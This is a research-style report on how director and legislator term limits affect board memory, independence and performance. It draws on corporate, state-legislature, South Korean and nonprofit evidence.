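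Suslava and colleagues' explanation is that directors' knowledge goes out of date sooner when the business changes quickly, so they argue against a uniform limit for all companies. But the evidence is mixed. Growth over three years made no clear difference, and when they studied share returns instead of valuations, only one of their growth measures gave a significant result. Companies also tend to grow more slowly as they age, while their directors' tenure rises. The researchers allowed for company age, but some of the apparent effect of tenure could still come from companies maturing.

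Livnat and Suslava later put more weight on the benefits of long service. In *Board Tenure and Firm Performance* (2021), they found that companies with longer board tenure went on to earn higher returns. They treat long tenure as a sign of stability, because satisfied shareholders leave a board alone. If that is right, long tenure is partly a result of good management, and a company could not improve itself just by keeping its directors longer.

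### One veteran or a board of veterans

A board of seven outside directors has an average tenure of ten years if each has served ten, or if one has served 28 and the other six have served seven each. Bonini, Deng and colleagues (2016), in *'Til death do us part*, argue that the second board is better and that studies of average tenure cannot distinguish the two.

Bonini and colleagues examined 2,137 companies in the S&P 1500 from 1998 to 2012, excluding banks and utilities. Independent directors averaged 7.6 years of service, but the longest-serving one on each board averaged almost sixteen. Among companies with an independent director who had served at least twenty years, two thirds had only one such director. The study first reproduced the inverted U using average tenure, but the relationship was no longer significant when the longest-serving director was removed from the average. That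 director's own tenure was associated with higher company value, with the greatest benefit at 21 to 25 years. This is close to the 21 years that Dou and colleagues considered the best length of service.

After Bonini and colleagues accounted for the tenure of the longest-serving director, longer average tenure among the other directors at best made no difference and in some tests was harmful. They therefore advise against term limits that apply to every director. A company can rotate most of its board and keep one person who remembers earlier crises. Each extra year served by the longest-serving director was also associated with about 3% lower odds of a shareholder class action against the company.

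Huang and Hilary's data partly support this view. Among boards with an average tenure of over eleven years, the loss of Q was smaller where directors' tenures varied widely (0.057) than where they were similar (0.155). But Huang and Hilary also found an inverted U when they replaced the average with the median, the tenure of the director in the middle. One veteran hardly affects a median, so a single director is unlikely to explain the whole curve.

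To try to show that long service causes the benefit, Bonini and colleagues used directors' ages when they joined, since those who join young can serve longer. The method works only if age at joining affects company value solely through length of service. That is doubtful, since a person who wins a seat at 40 may be exceptionally able. Bonini and colleagues also found that future veterans had better academic credentials and more board seats than other directors when they joined, so keeping an ordinary director for twenty years might achieve much less.

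*Long-tenured independent directors and firm performance* (Bonini, Deng and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the work, narrows the claim. The benefit went mainly to companies that were complex or mature, or that had changed chief executives several times during the director's service. Companies with entrenched management did not benefit. This fits the evidence on co-opted directors, because a director who has outlasted several chief executives is not co-opted.

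These results still shaped advice to boards in 2025. Cooley's *Activists demand board refreshment* (2025) reported the team's finding that companies with a few independent directors (usually just one) who had served fifteen or more years performed 6.5% better than companies with none. According to Morrison's *Study* (2025), boards with one or two such directors also did better than boards with many.

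Average tenure can reveal little about a board. *Why Your Board Should Include a Long-Tenured Director*, by John, Bonini and colleagues, describes the board of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023. Five of its twelve directors had served less than three years and seven had served thirteen years or more, so average tenure was at least 7.6 years, which is ordinary for a listed company. The paper attributes the collapse to a lack of experience of the company and its industry, but most of the directors knew the bank well. They lacked a background in banking, which more years on the same board would not have supplied. No director had one until a new member joined a few months before the collapse.

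### Company value is a poor measure of mission oversight

A mission board exists partly to stop decisions that investors would welcome. If it blocks a profitable product it considers dangerous, the company's market value may fall, and Huang and Hilary's method would count that as worse oversight. A board that approved everything might score well. Return on assets and the share price's reaction to an acquisition have the same defect.

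Their results on financial reporting are more relevant, because a board that guards a mission depends on honest information from managers as much as any other board does. The quality of accounts improved with average tenure up to roughly ten to twelve years. The comparison is still loose. Accounts follow detailed rules and outside auditors check them, but a company's reports about its social purpose or the safety of its products may have neither safeguard.

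Learning and loss of independence, which produce the curve, presumably affect mission boards too, but their relative strength could differ. As a simplification, *b* in the quadratic can represent the value of what directors learn, and *c* the harm from their growing deference. If deference does twice as much harm on a mission board, the peak moves from ten years to five, whereas it moves to twenty if what directors learn is worth twice as much.

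Huang and Hilary found that boards averaging over eleven years of service were associated with a loss of 0.205 in Q at companies led by their founder, compared with 0.094 at other companies. Short tenure was associated with a larger loss where outsiders found the company hard to understand. For boards averaging under eight years, the loss was 0.141 at companies that few financial analysts followed for their size. At companies with more analysts it was 0.020, too small to distinguish from zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both have co-founders as chief executives and sell a technology that outsiders struggle to assess, so both long and short service could be unusually harmful there. Lost independence would also be harder to correct on a self-perpetuating board, because outsiders can't vote its members out.

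A direct test would need a different measure of success, such as how often a company broke its public commitments, how soon the board found out and whether it acted. Counting the decisions a board blocked would not be enough. If a board never blocks anything, the managers may control it, or they may know it well enough not to propose what it would reject.

Sample size is also a problem. Huang and Hilary had 12,846 yearly observations, and the effect they found for a two-year change in average tenure was only about 1% of company value. Following a hundred mission boards for ten years would provide a thousand observations, probably too few to detect an effect that small. Evidence about mission boards therefore has to come mostly from individual cases in which oversight clearly worked or failed.

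## What happens to a board's memory when a rule forces experienced members out?

When a rule forces experienced members out, the people they oversee tend to gain influence. The best evidence comes from American state legislatures, where term limits weakened scrutiny of budgets and government agencies and strengthened governors. The problem is probably milder for boards, since they can set longer limits and plan for successors. The most detailed study of a compulsory limit on company directors, from South Korea, is more favourable to limits. Investors there welcomed forced departures at badly governed companies, but the study did not test whether boards lost knowledge they later needed.

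### A limit removes directors whom the board would have kept

Most research on tenure compares long-serving directors with newer ones, but the effect of a term limit is a different question. A limit removes everyone who reaches it, and it changes the outcome only for directors the board would otherwise have kept, either because they were useful or because keeping them was comfortable. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, objected in 2017 that term and age limits "force the arbitrary retirement of valuable directors", in a passage quoted by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

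A limit also changes how people behave before they reach it. Fouirnaies and Hall (2018) followed about 6,000 legislators in American states with term limits, using records of some 780,000 bills and more than 16 million votes. Once legislators could no longer run for re-election, they sponsored fewer bills, did less on committees and missed more votes, on average, than they had before. The drop was largest among those who never ran for office again.

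Directors may react differently from legislators. Jiang, Wan and Zhao found that independent directors in China, where a two-term limit applies (Kim, Kim and Kim, *Outside Director Tenure Limit*, 2023), challenge management late in their tenure. A departing director may want a seat on another board and so still have people to impress, unlike a legislator who is leaving politics.

### What a board remembers, and who else remembers it

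A director who remembers why the board rejected a proposal can judge whether its objection still holds when managers bring the proposal back. One who heard the chief executive promise a review can ask for the results. A second complaint about a manager looks minor to anyone who never heard the first. Long-serving directors also know which executives report bad news early and which hide it. This knowledge is the hardest to write down, partly because directors are reluctant to put it in the minutes.

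When directors leave, the chief executive, the staff and the company's lawyers still have much of this knowledge, and they may pass it on honestly. But the staff and lawyers normally take instructions from management, and the chief executive decides what is worth mentioning to new directors, who can't ask about a promise they have never heard of.

A term limit determines how quickly a board loses first-hand memory of its decisions. If starting dates are evenly spread and everyone serves to a limit of *L* years, the share of directors who were present for a decision *t* years ago is 1 − *t*/*L*. On a nine-seat board with a nine-year limit, six members were there for a decision made three years ago, three for one made six years ago, and none for one made nine years ago, except perhaps the chief executive. Early departures speed up the loss, and a mass departure like the one at OpenAI in 2023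 can remove most of a board's first-hand memory within days.

### Term limits in American state legislatures

Twenty-one American states adopted term limits for their legislators in the 1990s. Courts later struck down the limits in four states, and legislators repealed them in two. Kousser explains in *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* (2005) that the states are well suited to comparison because every state legislature shares power with a governor and courts, and all but one have two chambers.

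Voters imposed almost all the limits through ballot initiatives, against the wishes of most legislators. Studying these limits therefore avoids a problem in the research on companies, where a board's success may determine how long its members stay. States that allow ballot initiatives could still differ in other ways from those that don't.

The most common term limit for state legislators was eight years in each chamber, according to *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, a research review by Niemi and Rulison (2011). Turnover had been falling for decades before the limits. New members made up more than half of the average legislature after an election in the 1930s but less than a quarter in the 1980s. Term limits reversed the decline, sometimes abruptly. In Michigan, newcomers took 60% of the seats in the lower house in 1998 and later 84% of those in the upper house, though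 many new senators had already served in the lower house.

California had one of the strictest limits. Proposition 140, which voters passed in 1990, allowed six years in the Assembly and eight in the Senate, followed by a lifetime ban. Cain and Kousser (2004), in *Adapting to Term Limits*, compared the legislature's records from before and after:

- **Screening.** In a sample of 1,920 bills from four sessions, committees in both chambers stopped far fewer of the bills sent to them. The Senate also became almost twice as likely to strip out the contents of an Assembly bill and replace them.
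- **Budgets.** Line-by-line records of three spending areas over four budget cycles showed that legislators had become much less able to rewrite the governor's proposals.
- **Follow-up.** Legislators made far fewer requests for information from agencies after passing a budget. They also ordered fewer audits, and those audits covered less.

First-year legislators were as successful at passing bills as their predecessors had been and improved at the same rate, though interviews suggested that they learned faster. Cain and Kousser attribute the decline largely to committees, whose members and chairs changed so often that the committees lost their "collective memory" in many policy areas. They also concluded that the successful investigation of California's insurance commissioner, Chuck Quackenbush, depended on the skills of particular legislators, and that a less experienced legislature might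 not always have such people.

Proposition 140 also cut spending on the legislature's staff, and most of the cuts fell on nonpartisan experts. California therefore lost experienced legislators and experienced advisers in the same decade, and the loss of advisers may explain part of the weaker oversight.

### Why governors gained

Kousser attributes the governors' advantage in budget talks to differences in patience as well as knowledge. According to Wikisum's *Kousser*, a set of student notes on the book, he modelled the talks as a game in which two sides divide a dollar. Legislators with little time left in office are less willing to draw out a dispute, and inexperienced ones misjudge how long the governor will hold out.

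In the standard version of this game, the sides take turns to make offers and every round of delay makes the dollar worth less to them. If the proposer keeps a fraction *p* of the value after each round and the other side keeps *r*, the first proposer gets:

share = (1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

Suppose the governor makes the first offer and each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 10% for both sides, so that *p* and *r* are both 0.9. The governor gets about 53% and the legislature 47%. If the reduction is 20% for the legislature instead, its share falls to 29%, even though its formal powers are the same. A director who must leave in three months is in a similar position to the legislature when the chief executive asks for more time to answer a question.

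Evidence from other states supports this. *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) used a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states. It found that term limits increased the influence of governors and government agencies, reduced that of majority-party leaders and committee chairs, and had almost no effect on what kind of people won election. Because the survey relies on what legislators reported in a single year, it is weaker evidence than California's records. But Niemi and Rulison cite a study of budget records in several states that found "a significant erosion of legislative independence".

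Some of the harshest criticism of legislative term limits came from interested parties. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report Chronicles Downside of Term Limits* (2006) describes a joint study that concluded the limits had made legislatures less powerful, less diverse and less civil. The three organisations behind the study exist to support state lawmakers, whose careers the limits cut short.

Weaker oversight did not clearly produce worse laws. Niemi and Rulison found that term limits made lawmaking more chaotic but had no evident effect on the quality of policies, though quality is hard to measure. In California, bills even became broader and more complex, perhaps because new legislators relied more on expert staff to draft them.

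### Departures also break relationships

Inexperienced legislators need information, and lobbyists readily supply it. Michigan Public's *Research on term limits shows lobbyists, special interests win* (2017) reported this as the main lesson of a book based on 13 years of research in Michigan. However, lobbyists' influence also depends on friendships with legislators, which term limits end.

In *K Street on main*, Strickland and Crosson (2022) tested the second effect with lists of registered lobbyists from all the states, covering 28 years. They measured how often clients shared a lobbyist, on the theory that well-connected lobbyists attract many clients. For each state and year, they divided the number of client pairs with a lobbyist in common by the number of possible pairs. In a small extract from Alaska's list for 2000, three of 190 possible pairs shared a lobbyist, a score of 0.016.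 Scores were lower where turnover was higher and in states with term limits.

*America's Crowded Statehouses* finds that interest groups have each hired more lobbyists since the late 1980s and attributes part of the increase to term limits. If no single lobbyist can promise access to powerful veteran legislators, a client may need to hire several. Legislators' relations with agency officials seem to have changed less. *Limiting More Than Terms* (Hardwick 2024) used a survey of state agency heads and found no effect of term limits on how often legislators and officials dealt with each other.

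New directors depend on the chief executive for information, much as new legislators depend on governors and lobbyists, but they don't start out with a fifteen-year friendship with the chief executive. When a rule forces out an experienced director, the board loses that director's knowledge along with any undue loyalty to the chief executive, so it gains only if the loyalty did more harm than the knowledge did good.

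### How closely a board resembles a legislature

In some ways a board has more to lose than a legislature when experienced members leave. When Niemi and Rulison wrote, nearly three quarters of the states limited how many consecutive terms a governor could serve, so the executive in those states also changed regularly. Few companies set a term limit for the chief executive. Most boards also have no staff of their own, while even California's legislature kept some experts after its staff was cut. And directors usually work part time, so they learn less about the organisation in a year than full-time legislators learn about the legislature.

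Other differences between boards and legislatures favour the board. It can choose a longer limit and recruit people who already know the industry. It can also stagger departures, whereas by 1996 California's Proposition 140 had removed every Assembly member who was in office in 1990. New legislators often arrive in large groups because many seats are elected on the same day.

A limit may also shift power within a board, towards the chair or another member with strong formal powers. An LSE post (2020) contrasts Kentucky's legislature, which has no term limits and a weak speaker, with Oklahoma's, which has term limits and in the early 2000s had a speaker with wide powers over committees and bills. Two states are weak evidence, and Carey and colleagues found that party leaders lost influence under term limits. Both findings could be true if leaders have more formal powers but less time to use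 them. Cain and Kousser found that speakers of California's Assembly had less than two years to make an impact.

The decline in California's follow-up work is the finding most relevant to boards. A board rarely rewrites a budget line by line, but it does request information, order audits and check whether managers kept their promises, all of which depend on someone remembering what to ask about.

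### Tenure rules for listed companies

National limits on the tenure of independent directors differ most in what happens when a director reaches them.

| Place | Limit for independent directors | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Nine years | The director can stay, but the board must explain why it still considers the director independent |
| Hong Kong | Nine years, fully in force from 2031 | The director can stay without independent status, or return as independent after three years |
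| Singapore | Nine years | The director loses independent status |
| India | Two five-year terms | The director can return after a three-year break |
| Mainland China | Six years | The director must give up the independent seat |
| South Korea | Six years at one company, nine in a business group | The director must leave and cannot return as an outside director |

The United Kingdom's rule is the mildest. Its Corporate Governance Code lists more than nine years of service among the signs that a director may no longer be independent. Companies must follow the code or explain why they have not, so the rule forces nobody out. Singapore once let directors stay past the limit if large and small shareholders approved in separate votes, according to Kim and colleagues. Bamboo Works, a business news outlet, reports that the maximum is now nine years in Singapore and six in mainland China.

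When Hong Kong's stock exchange proposed a nine-year cap in 2024, only 51% of member companies supported it, according to ISS-Corporate's *Overstaying Their Welcome*. Opponents said that long-serving directors had expertise that companies in specialised industries would struggle to replace. Qi's *HKEX sticks to its guns on limits for independent non executive directors* reports that the exchange kept the cap but extended the transition from three years to six. The exchange also lengthened the break before a director can return from the proposed two years to three. CFA Institute's *An Evolutionary Approach to Corporate Governance Reform* (2025) notes that a three-year break is common in the region, including in Singapore and India.

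Simmons & Simmons' *HKEX announces consultation conclusions on Corporate Governance Code* sets out the two phases. From a company's first annual meeting on or after 1 July 2028, directors who have served nine years or more may not make up half or more of its independent directors. From the first annual meeting on or after 1 July 2031, none of its independent directors may have served that long. Howse Williams' *Review of Corporate Governance Code and Related Listing Rules* explains that the exchange measures a director's service at the end of the annual meeting, so a director can't cross the limit unnoticed between meetings.

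Bamboo Works objected that Hong Kong's rule is unfair because it applies to independent directors but not to executives on the same board. This difference also affects the board's memory, since after nine years every independent director has been replaced at least once, while the executives may have been there throughout.

A term limit can force many experienced directors out at once, depending on when it starts counting their service. India's Companies Act 2013 ignored earlier service and started everyone's ten years on 1 April 2014, as IiAS's *It's a small world after all* (2024) explains. Directors who were already veterans could stay for another decade and then had to leave at about the same time. IiAS's *The 2024 board refresh* counted 198 companies in the NIFTY 500, an index of large Indian companies, that still had at least one such director in March 2023, down from 253 two years earlier,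 so many companies had started replacing them early. In *Corporate governance trends in India*, Russell Reynolds Associates expected the deadline to produce a wave of new appointments and urged boards to rethink the skills they needed instead of replacing like with like.

The United States has no comparable national rule, and few companies set their own term limits. Tonello, Marchis-Mouren and Jones report in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* that companies with term limits typically set them at 12 to 15 years, partly to preserve institutional knowledge. Retirement ages for directors have become less common in the Russell 3000, which includes many smaller companies, as well as in the S&P 500. The share of Russell 3000 companies with one fell from 38.8% in 2021 to 35.6% in 2025.

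American public companies are also bringing in new directors more slowly. New directors held 8.6% of Russell 3000 board seats in 2025, down from 13.3% in 2022, and 51% of the companies appointed none. Tonello and colleagues suggest that boards wanted continuity during political and economic uncertainty.

### What happened when South Korea forced directors out

South Korea's rule is the closest thing to an experiment on forced departures. The government announced in September 2019 that outside directors could no longer be re-elected after six years at a company or nine in a business group. The rule took effect the following January, two months before most companies held their annual meetings.

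Kim and colleagues studied 1,839 companies outside finance and utilities. At 637 of them, at least one outside director was over the limit. The 803 directors over the limit had served about nine years on average. Almost half left at the 2020 meetings, and most of the others could finish their current terms.

When the government published the final rule, shares in the affected companies did better on average than those of similar companies with no director over the limit. But Kim and colleagues' estimates imply that the effect ranged from a gain of 8.0% at companies with the worst governance rating to a loss of 7.0% at those with the best. On the rating scale of 0 to 5, the effect changes from a gain to a loss at about 2.7. Many companies had no rating, so the exact figures are uncertain.

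Kim and colleagues' results suggest that investors expected forced departures to help badly governed companies and harm well-governed ones. The results support this better than they support the paper's broader conclusion that long tenure entrenches directors more than it adds to their expertise.

The annual meetings provided a second test because investors did not know in advance whether audit committee members would leave. Members could legally stay past the limit if the company failed to elect a successor. When such a member left, the company's shares returned about 2.2 percentage points more than the market's movements would predict over the 21 trading days around the meeting. Shares fell sharply at companies that extended a long-serving director's term, but there were only six of them.

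Korean companies must also disclose how each outside director votes, which let Kim and colleagues count objections. In 2018 and 2019, directors over the limit voted against 0.067% of proposals, compared with 0.150% for other outside directors at the same companies. Both rates reflect few objections, about 15 in 22,454 votes and 28 in 18,611. Newly elected directors objected to 0.177% of proposals in 2020 and 2021, more than three times the earlier rate of the long-serving directors at those companies.

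It is unclear how much of that increase came from the rule. Both first-term and second-term directors objected much more often in 2021, but not in 2020, when the rule took effect. Objections from second-term directors, who could no longer hope for re-election, did not rise significantly more than those from first-term directors. Something else that affected every board may have caused the 2021 increase.

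Votes are also a poor guide to how much memory a board has lost. A new director may object out of independence or because they don't know the background. A veteran may persuade managers to withdraw a bad proposal before it reaches a vote, leaving no objection in the records. To measure the harm from lost memory, researchers would have to follow the affected companies for years and count repeated mistakes, broken promises and missed warnings.

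Some companies tried to avoid the rule. A few let audit committee members stay by not electing successors. Others changed their articles of association to lengthen directors' current terms from two years to three. Companies that had split off from another firm sometimes ignored the years a director had served at that firm, although the rule counted them.

Business groups complained that the limit prevented directors from building expertise. Choi reported in *Tenure of Outside Directors in Korean Large Corporations* that the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry found outside directors at major companies had served about two and a half years on average. That is close to the three-year average that a six-year limit would produce if starting dates were evenly spread. The departures continued after the first round. In *Term Limits Lead to Replacement of 84 Outside Directors at Major Corporations*,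 Kim counted 346 outside directors at large business groups whose terms expired in March 2021, 84 of whom could not be reappointed.

Age limits also force directors out. Guo, Liu and Nari Abyaneh (2025) examined mandatory retirement policies at American companies from 1994 to 2020 and found that companies with such a policy were worth more. Companies that most needed monitoring were more likely to adopt one, and those that relied on directors for advice were less likely to. This agrees with the Korean evidence that forced departures help some companies more than others. But the American companies chose their policies, and statistical corrections may not remove every difference between companies that adopted one and those that didn't.

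None of this research isolates the effect of losing a board's memory. There also seems to be no good evidence on directors who return after a break. South Korea does not let directors who were forced out return as outside directors, Hong Kong's cap has not yet forced anyone out, and directors who left Indian boards in 2024 can't return before 2027.

### How a board can keep its memory

The simplest remedy is to make members' service overlap. Research by Li and Wahid on American companies from 2000 to 2012, summarised by Kim and colleagues, found that boards with a wide mix of tenures were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor performance. Audit committees with such a mix were less likely to oversee accounts that later needed correction. These are correlations, but they suggest that a board can have both newcomers and veterans without becoming weaker. A board could also exempt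 one veteran from its limit, as Bonini and colleagues' findings on the longest-serving director suggest, but the rest of the board, or the chief executive, could then grant the exemption as a favour.

Written records are easy to keep but help only if somebody reads them. Minutes usually record what a board decided and leave out much of the reasoning. A more useful record would list the objections members raised, the promises managers made and the date the board should check each one. California's legislators had an audit office and a formal way to request information from agencies both before and after term limits, but they used them less after term limits.

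Cain and Kousser recommended a procedure that relies less on memory. When subcommittees of both chambers agreed on a budget item, the legislature would "lock" it so that later negotiators could not easily reopen it. A board could adopt a similar rule that past commitments stay in force until it votes to change them. Managers who wanted to change a commitment would then have to raise it with the board, even if every director who had approved it had left.

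Training new members has had disappointing results. California set up an institute to teach new legislators the rules and process. Cain and Kousser compared the Assembly members first elected in 1996 and 1998 and found that training had no apparent effect on how many of their bills passed, although trained members wrote shorter bills that changed more sections of the law. Overseeing an agency takes different skills from passing bills, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit for oversight, and Cain and Kousser still recommended more oversight training. Niemi and Rulison thought training helped somewhat but might never replace time in office.

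Former members can act as advisers. Hong Kong allows something similar, as a director who reaches nine years can stay on the board without independent status. The board keeps the director's knowledge, but also any friendship with the chief executive that the limit was meant to interrupt. Legislatures have developed informal versions of this. According to Niemi and Rulison, moves from the lower chamber to the upper one rose by 150% between 1994 and 2002 in states with limits of six to eight years. California's Senate, which had more experienced members, also began to rewrite more of the Assembly's bills. Experienced members seem to have kept their influence, so former members who advise a board may still make many of its decisions.

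The remaining option is for the board to have its own staff. Legislatures with term limits tended to hire more experienced staff, and Cain and Kousser wanted California to restore its nonpartisan budget office to its former size. The equivalent for a board is a secretary, lawyer or small research team that it appoints and can dismiss. No study has tested whether this preserves a board's memory. But it does address the problem California had when it cut its experts while veteran legislators were leaving, because someone outside management would still know what earlier directors had asked for. Staff who stay much longer than directors could become powerful, so the board would need to review their appointments as well.

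## What limits do nonprofits set, and do they help?

Most American nonprofits give board members fixed terms. In recent surveys, between half and three quarters also cap the number of consecutive terms, usually at six or nine years in total. It is much harder to say whether the caps help, because the surveys don't measure how well the organisations perform. Nonprofits are still a useful comparison because most of their boards fill their own seats, as many mission-controlling boards do. Their experience also shows that a board can easily set aside a limit it wrote for itself.

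### How many boards have limits

The figures showing that 95% of boards have terms and 54% have term limits come from *Leading with Intent*, BoardSource's recurring survey of nonprofit chief executives and board chairs. BoardSource attributes them to the most recent edition, without naming the year, on a page last updated on 17 November 2026. According to its *Survey collection*, BoardSource collected responses for the 2026 edition from June to August 2026, and its *Available Briefs* lists terms and term limits among the subjects of the first results. The 54% could therefore come from either the 2026 edition or the 2023 edition.

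BoardSource's *Leading with Intent* (2017) found that 72% of boards limited consecutive terms, up from 63% in 1994. In the editions between those years, the share ranged from 58% to 73%.

Some of the drop may come from a change in who answered. The 2017 edition covered charities, foundations and other nonprofits, while the 2026 edition covers only public charities, 468 of them according to BoardSource's *Overview of LWI Participants*. If the 54% is from 2026, this change could explain the whole drop only if every foundation and other non-charity in the 2017 sample had a limit, which would put the charities' own figure that year at about 55%. BoardSource warns that its respondents differ from one edition to the next and that it has not tested the changes statistically, so the drop is weak evidence that nonprofits are abandoning limits.

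Wealthier institutions report higher rates of term limits. C3 Nonprofit Consulting Group surveyed 63 private and community foundations for its 2025–2026 report and found limits at 75% of them, most often three consecutive three-year terms. CAPTRUST's *Nonprofit Board Member Term Limits*, an article by an investment adviser to endowments and foundations, reports limits at 66% of the nonprofits in its 2025 survey and "term limits of four years or longer" at 40% of the larger ones. The 40% figure probably refers to the length of a single term, because four years would be an oddly low threshold for a total limit that is usually six.

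*Board Member Terms* (2021), from AGB, an association of college governing boards, reports limits on consecutive terms at 74.4% of independent colleges and 52.2% of public ones. Terms average 3.2 years at independent colleges and 5.5 years at public ones, so two terms last about six and eleven years, respectively. Governors or legislatures choose many public board members and can decline to reappoint them, which may make a limit seem less necessary.

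Even the lowest of these figures is far above the share at listed companies, where Tonello and colleagues note that term limits remain rare. Nonprofit limits are also shorter. The most common, two three-year terms, keeps average tenure far below ten years, the average at which Huang and Hilary found that listed companies were worth most.

In practice, members can serve for longer than these limits suggest, because many boards let them rejoin after a year away, according to CAPTRUST.

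### Why the surveys may overstate good practice

None of BoardSource's recent figures comes from a random sample. In 2016 BoardSource invited 22,708 members of its network of nonprofit leaders and also promoted an open link through partner organisations and social media. It received 1,759 responses, so fewer than 8% of those invited answered, even if none of the responses came through the open link. The 2026 survey was open to every nonprofit chief executive and board chair, and those who completed it received a governance toolkit.

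An executive who follows a governance organisation, and wants a governance toolkit, probably works with a board that takes governance seriously. Such boards may be more likely to have term limits, particularly as BoardSource recommends them. Suppose a fraction *p* of all boards have limits, and these boards are *r* times as likely to answer as the others. The survey will then find:

reported share = *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

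If 40% of boards have term limits, and those boards are twice as likely to answer a survey as boards without them, the survey will report that 57% have limits. The next table reverses this calculation to show what the true share would be for each published figure.

| Survey | Reported share with limits | True share if *r* = 1.5 | True share if *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoardSource, latest figure | 54% | 44% | 37% |
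| BoardSource, 2017 edition | 72% | 63% | 56% |
| CAPTRUST, 2025 | 66% | 56% | 49% |
| C3 Nonprofit Consulting Group, 2025–2026 | 75% | 67% | 60% |

Nobody knows the true value of *r*. It could even be below one, if executives with troublesome boards were the most eager to get the toolkit. But modest differences in who responds can shift the result by ten or fifteen percentage points, enough to change whether most nonprofits appear to have term limits.

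A larger sample would not correct this, because it would reduce only chance error. Chance error is a separate and serious problem for the foundation survey, since even a perfectly random sample of 63 respondents would leave a margin of about eleven points either side of 75%. BoardSource's 2026 sample resembles the country's nonprofits in regional spread, but that doesn't help much because a charity's location has little to do with how carefully its board governs.

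BoardSource used a better design for its 2012 edition, surveying its own members and, separately, a national random sample of nonprofits with no connection to it. Comparing the two groups is a direct way to estimate how much its usual respondents differ from other nonprofits, though a random sample can mislead if the response rate is low.

### What the law leaves to the bylaws

American law mostly leaves term limits to each organisation. A state can restrict the length of a term without restricting how many terms a member serves, as the California statute does. CAPTRUST notes that some states have rules or guidelines on term limits and that others leave the matter to the organisation. Federal tax law doesn't require a charity to limit its directors' service. Larger charities report on Form 990, their annual return to the Internal Revenue Service, how many board members are independent and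 whether they have a conflict-of-interest policy, but the form has no question about term limits.

New Hampshire's Department of Justice publishes BoardSource's *governance practices* (2016), which recommends term limits except for family foundations, because they may have few qualified and interested candidates. The Minnesota Council of Nonprofits sets a voluntary standard of no more than nine consecutive years on a board.

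Nine years is also a familiar threshold in Britain. The Charity Governance Code is a voluntary standard for charities in England and Wales. Under its 2020 edition, which was replaced in 2025, trustees could serve more than nine years, but charities were supposed to review any later reappointment with particular rigour and explain it in their annual report. The United Kingdom's code for listed companies works in a similar way.

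Term limits are usually set in the bylaws, which the directors they apply to may be able to change. Bill Altavilla, an adviser at CAPTRUST, describes serving on a board where four members, a majority, joined in the same year and were due to leave together. The board passed a resolution that let all four stay for two more years, and two accepted. This was sensible, since the board would otherwise have lost most of its members at once. But a board that wanted to keep its friends could pass the same resolution and give the same reason. On a self-perpetuating board, a limit is firm only if someone outside the board must approve exceptions.

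### The case for limits

The argument for term limits most specific to nonprofits is that they spare a board from having to dismiss unproductive members. Most nonprofit board members are volunteers, many are also donors, and colleagues find it painful to tell them they are no longer useful. BoardSource's *Board Governance Best Practices for Nonprofit Organizations* describes regular turnover as a "respectful and efficient method for removing unproductive members". Altavilla has seen organisations give a seat to a major donor and later find that the donor was holding them back. Without a limit, he says, the board can feel too indebted to ask the donor to leave.

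When terms last three years and are renewable, a board can already remove an unproductive member by refusing to renew the term. A limit matters only when the board is unwilling to do so, and the organisation may then keep that member for the full six or nine years. After the same period, the limit also removes productive members, whom a board willing to refuse renewals could keep.

Few boards can rely on members to leave voluntarily. In BoardSource's 2017 edition, 79% of chief executives and 82% of chairs agreed that most of their board members were eager to stay for as long as the bylaws allowed. Eric Bailey, who leads CAPTRUST's endowment and foundation practice, says that members feel "relieved" by term limits and that he knows of nobody who wants to be a permanent volunteer. Both accounts can be true if members see the limit as the natural length of the job and want to finish it, but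 are then glad to stop. The limit would then set an expectation as well as force people out, and a long limit could encourage some members to stay longer than they would have without one.

Supporters also expect limits to widen recruitment. BoardSource argues that they make room for talented people who can give only a few years, and Bailey thinks candidates are more willing to join when they know the commitment will end. The benefit Bailey describes may come from fixed terms, which 95% of boards already have, rather than from term limits. A candidate can decline a second term whether or not the bylaws prohibit a third.

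Limits create vacancies, but the board still decides who fills them. CAPTRUST cites a study in the *Alabama Law Review* that found a strong negative correlation between incumbency and board diversity, and infers that limits make boards more diverse. BoardSource's survey data give little support for this. Between 1994 and 2017 the share of boards with limits rose from 63% to 72%, while the share of board members who were white fell from 86% to 84%, though the comparison is rough because the samples changed. In the same survey, only 10% of chief executives at 363 organisations with no people of colour on the board said that demographics were a high priority in recruiting, which suggests why vacancies might not be enough.

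The third argument is that a limit can break up the dominant small group that BoardSource warns about. In a young charity, that group is often the founder and the people the founder first invited. But a limit may not reduce the founder's influence. If the founder is also the chief executive and helps choose the replacements, a limit can leave the board co-opted, as it can at a company.

A small group can also keep control by rotating through the main offices. Altavilla says that many boards play "musical chairs" because few volunteers want to lead, so the same three or four people take turns as chair, vice chair, treasurer and secretary. Separate limits on officers would not stop this, but a limit on board service eventually would. This makes BoardSource's exception for family foundations awkward, because they have the fewest candidates but are also where a founder's circle is likely to be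 most secure.

### The case against limits

The strongest practical objection to term limits is that volunteers are scarce. Nonprofit Law Blog's *2026 Leading with Intent Survey* (2026) summarises BoardSource's previous survey, in which boards found recruitment difficult because too few people were interested, candidates lacked the skills the board wanted, and service took too much time. BoardSource's 2017 edition put the average board at 15 members. With a six-year limit, a board of that size must find 2.5 new members a year even if nobody leaves early. A nine-year limit reduces this to 1.7, and a twelve-year limit to about 1.3. A small charity that struggles to recruit can therefore halve the number of new members it needs each year by doubling its limit rather than abolishing it.

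Staggered terms make replacing members more predictable, but they can't prevent unexpected resignations. Bailey describes boards that were due to lose a quarter of their members to term limits and then lost another quarter to resignations, which he says happened often during the pandemic. A bylaw could allow for this by letting a member stay one extra year when, for example, more than a third of the seats fall vacant at once. Writing the condition in advance would give the board less freedom to grant extensions as favours.

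Short limits also leave little time to train leaders. Under a six-year limit, a member who spends one three-year term learning the organisation and two years running a committee has only one year left to chair the board. Bailey says that when terms are too short, boards have to pick a future chair almost as soon as that person joins. Extensions for officers, like those in the ACLU of Minnesota's bylaws, solve this problem, but they give the longest service to the people who already have the most power. But BoardSource argues that limiting the chair's own term protects the organisation from an ineffective chair and a good chair from exhaustion.

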